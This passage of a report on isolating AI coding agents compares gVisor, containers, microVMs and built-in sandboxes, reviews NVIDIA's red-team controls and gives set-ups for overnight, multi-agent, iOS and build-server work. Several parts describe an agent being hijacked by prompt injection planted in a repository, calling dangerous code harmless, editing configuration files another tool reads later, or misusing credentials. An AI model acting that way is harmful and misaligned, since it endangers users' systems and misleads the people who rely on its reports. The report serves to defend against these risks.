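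A typical memory-heavy Python workload then crashed. Linux divides a process's memory into areas and by default allows 65,530 of them. The workload had used a few hundred areas in the old sandbox but used over 500 times as many in gVisor. gVisor assigned memory addresses from the top down and positions in the underlying file from the bottom up, so Linux couldn't merge neighbouring areas. Snowflake made the directions match, which reduced the number of areas by a factor of 182 in an internal benchmark.

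Another bug crashed programs that used the forecasting package Prophet, because gVisor erased part of a library's data while loading it. Start-up was also slow on busy machines until Snowflake moved some of the preparation to an earlier stage.

*SEE++* (Jain, Baker and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Snowflake's post, reports that a standard set of data-processing queries ran 1.5% faster in gVisor than in the old sandbox. This result doesn't show how much gVisor slows code compared with running it directly.

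Snowflake and Tencent had engineers who could repair gVisor, which most programmers can't do. But both companies contributed fixes to the public version, so later users should have fewer of these problems.

### Do fewer interruptions mean more finished work?

Some loss of speed may be worth it if the agent can work longer without stopping for approval. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of Claude Code's auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests).

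Auto mode may not have caused the difference. Programmers who turn on a new feature early may already use agents more, or have the kind of work that agents do well. A team with thorough tests might trust auto mode sooner and also merge changes faster. Anthropic doesn't describe any correction for these differences, or say what period the comparison covers or who was in the comparison group. A trial that switched auto mode on for some teams at random would be much better evidence.

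More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software, since the same work can go into one large request or several small ones. The figure is also for an automatic reviewer, not a container. It makes it plausible that fewer interruptions help, but a team can't use it to estimate how much time a container would save.

### NVIDIA's controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. It lists three controls for coding agents as required and six as recommended.

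| Control | Built-in sandbox | Container or virtual machine for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Required: block network access to arbitrary sites | Yes by default, for sandboxed commands | Only with a firewall or proxy |
| Required: block writes outside the workspace | Mostly, for sandboxed commands | Yes, unless the user mounts more |
| Required: block writes to configuration files | Partly | Only if the user protects them |
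| Recommended: block reads outside the workspace | Only if the user sets this up | Yes, unless the user mounts more |
| Recommended: sandbox the editor and everything it starts | No | Whatever runs inside |
| Recommended: use a separate kernel | No | MicroVMs and full virtual machines only |
| Recommended: require approval for every exception | Possible with one-time approvals | Not without a permission system |
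| Recommended: inject secrets from outside | No | Some products |
| Recommended: clear out old code and secrets | No | Yes, if the user deletes and rebuilds it |

Built-in sandboxes do better on NVIDIA's required controls, while whole-agent environments do better on its recommended ones. By default, neither fully meets the requirement to protect configuration files, which applies even inside the project and doesn't allow the user to approve changes by the agent. For example, Codex makes its own configuration directory read-only, but an agent could still edit a `CLAUDE.md` file that Claude Code reads later.

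NVIDIA also says that a user's approval of an action shouldn't cover later repeats of it. Repeated requests could make approval fatigue worse, so NVIDIA suggests letting the agent work freely in most of the workspace and allowing a few specific exceptions in advance. The user then has to approve only unusual requests, and a company can block access to its most sensitive files whatever the user decides.

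The list is mainly about prompt injection. NVIDIA leaves inaccurate output to the user, so a team that follows every item still needs backups.

### Using both kinds of boundary

Running a built-in sandbox inside a container can provide most of the benefits of both, because the sandbox adds tighter limits on commands to the container's limits on the whole agent.

In an unprivileged container, the user turns on Claude Code's weaker inner sandbox with the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting. This is a reasonable compromise if the container is well configured, because the container still protects the host. Giving the container extra privileges to run the full inner sandbox is usually worse, because it weakens the container's isolation from the host. The setting should stay off when Claude Code runs directly on the host, where there is no container around the sandbox.

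A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the normal inner sandbox can usually run there without weakening the protection of the host. The user still has to maintain two sets of rules and work out which one blocked a command. This extra work is probably worthwhile for a container a team uses every day, but not for a ten-minute job.

### A supervised edit in a trusted project

If the programmer trusts the project and watches the agent fix the failing test, set-up time matters most. The built-in sandbox is best, with access blocked to the directories that hold keys. The laptop already has the right tools, and the programmer can stop the agent or undo a bad edit. Building a container just for this job would take longer than the job itself.

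The remaining risk is in the parts of the session outside the sandbox, especially MCP servers that can change remote systems. The agent can also delete uncommitted work, so the user should commit it first. If the project contains a password for a live database, the user should remove it before starting.

### An overnight run

Nobody is there to notice a mistake during an overnight run, so the whole agent should be in a container or microVM. An hour spent setting up the container is also easier to justify when the agent will work for eight hours.

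The user has to choose whether the agent in the container runs in auto mode or bypass mode. Auto mode can judge whether a remote action fits the request, but after repeated blocks it goes back to asking the user, and an overnight run may then wait until morning. Bypass mode avoids this wait but doesn't review remote actions. If the agent can change anything that other people use, auto mode is the better choice, because losing a night's work is usually less serious than damaging a shared system. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs overnight research agents in auto mode and reviews their pull requests in the morning.

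The main remaining risk is what the agent can do with its credentials and access to permitted domains. The user should give the agent its own copy of the project and a token for one repository, and set a spending limit in case it keeps repeating the same failed attempt overnight.

### An unfamiliar repository

The choice here depends mainly on the risk that the project itself is hostile. Its build scripts may contain malicious code, and its documentation may contain a prompt injection. The programmer should use a microVM or cloud session with no personal files and only the network access the job needs. If the code seems likely to be dangerous, a full or cloud virtual machine is the safer choice.

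The agent's own login is also at risk in an ordinary dev container. SideKernel keeps Claude's login on the host and injects it into requests, so code in the project can't read it after the first sign-in.

Even in a strong sandbox, a planted instruction could make the agent describe dangerous code as harmless, and the user might believe it and run the project on the host. The agent's opinion alone isn't a good reason to move the project out of the sandbox.

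### Several agents on one project

When several agents work at once, the choice depends mainly on how well each option keeps them from interfering with each other. One agent might edit a file while another is testing it, or two might try to start a server on the same port. Giving each agent its own container and its own clone of the repository solves both problems. The containers can all start from the same image, so the extra set-up is small.

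Memory may limit how many agents can run at once. Fedora Magazine's example gives a microVM 4 GB, so four of them could use up to 16 GB. On a laptop with less memory, ordinary containers or cloud sessions may be more practical. Linked worktrees take less disk space than full clones but are less independent because they share Git data.

The agents can still conflict outside their containers, for example if they all use the same test database. Changes that work separately may also fail when combined, so someone has to run the full test suite after merging them.

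### An iOS app

Building and testing an iOS app requires Xcode, which does not run in Linux containers. For supervised work, the simplest choice is the agent tool's built-in sandbox on a Mac, preferably under a separate user account. The agent can work on other parts of the project, such as the app's server, in a container.

A spare Mac or a macOS virtual machine is safer for long unattended runs. Prasakis mentions CUA, a tool that boots full macOS virtual machines, but calls it heavy.

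Some of Apple's tools may need to run outside the built-in sandbox, where they have all the account's rights. The biggest remaining risk is then that an attacker could use the developer's signing key to make a malicious app appear to come from that developer. If possible, the agent's account should have no access to this key, and a person should sign and publish the finished app.

### A build server

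A build server tests many people's changes and often holds the credentials needed to publish the finished software. The choice of sandbox therefore depends mainly on whether an untrusted change could access those credentials. Each agent job should run in a new container or virtual machine that holds no publishing credentials. The agent can propose a fix as a pull request, and a separate job can publish it after a person approves it.

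Start-up time matters more on a server that starts a new environment for every job than on a laptop. Khan estimates that a server running 500 container operations a day would save about five minutes by using an SSD instead of a hard disk. That saving is too small to justify reusing the same container for different people's code. *Tracekit Box* describes Firecracker as fast enough to give each job its own virtual machine. Tencent preferred gVisor partly because it works inside ordinary virtual machines, whereas microVMs would have required physical servers, which cost more.

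The server's operator should also follow GitLab's advice and enforce the network limits outside the job. Even then, a harmful change could get through review and run later with the publishing credentials. Reviewers should check changes to build scripts especially closely, because these scripts can run before the tests.
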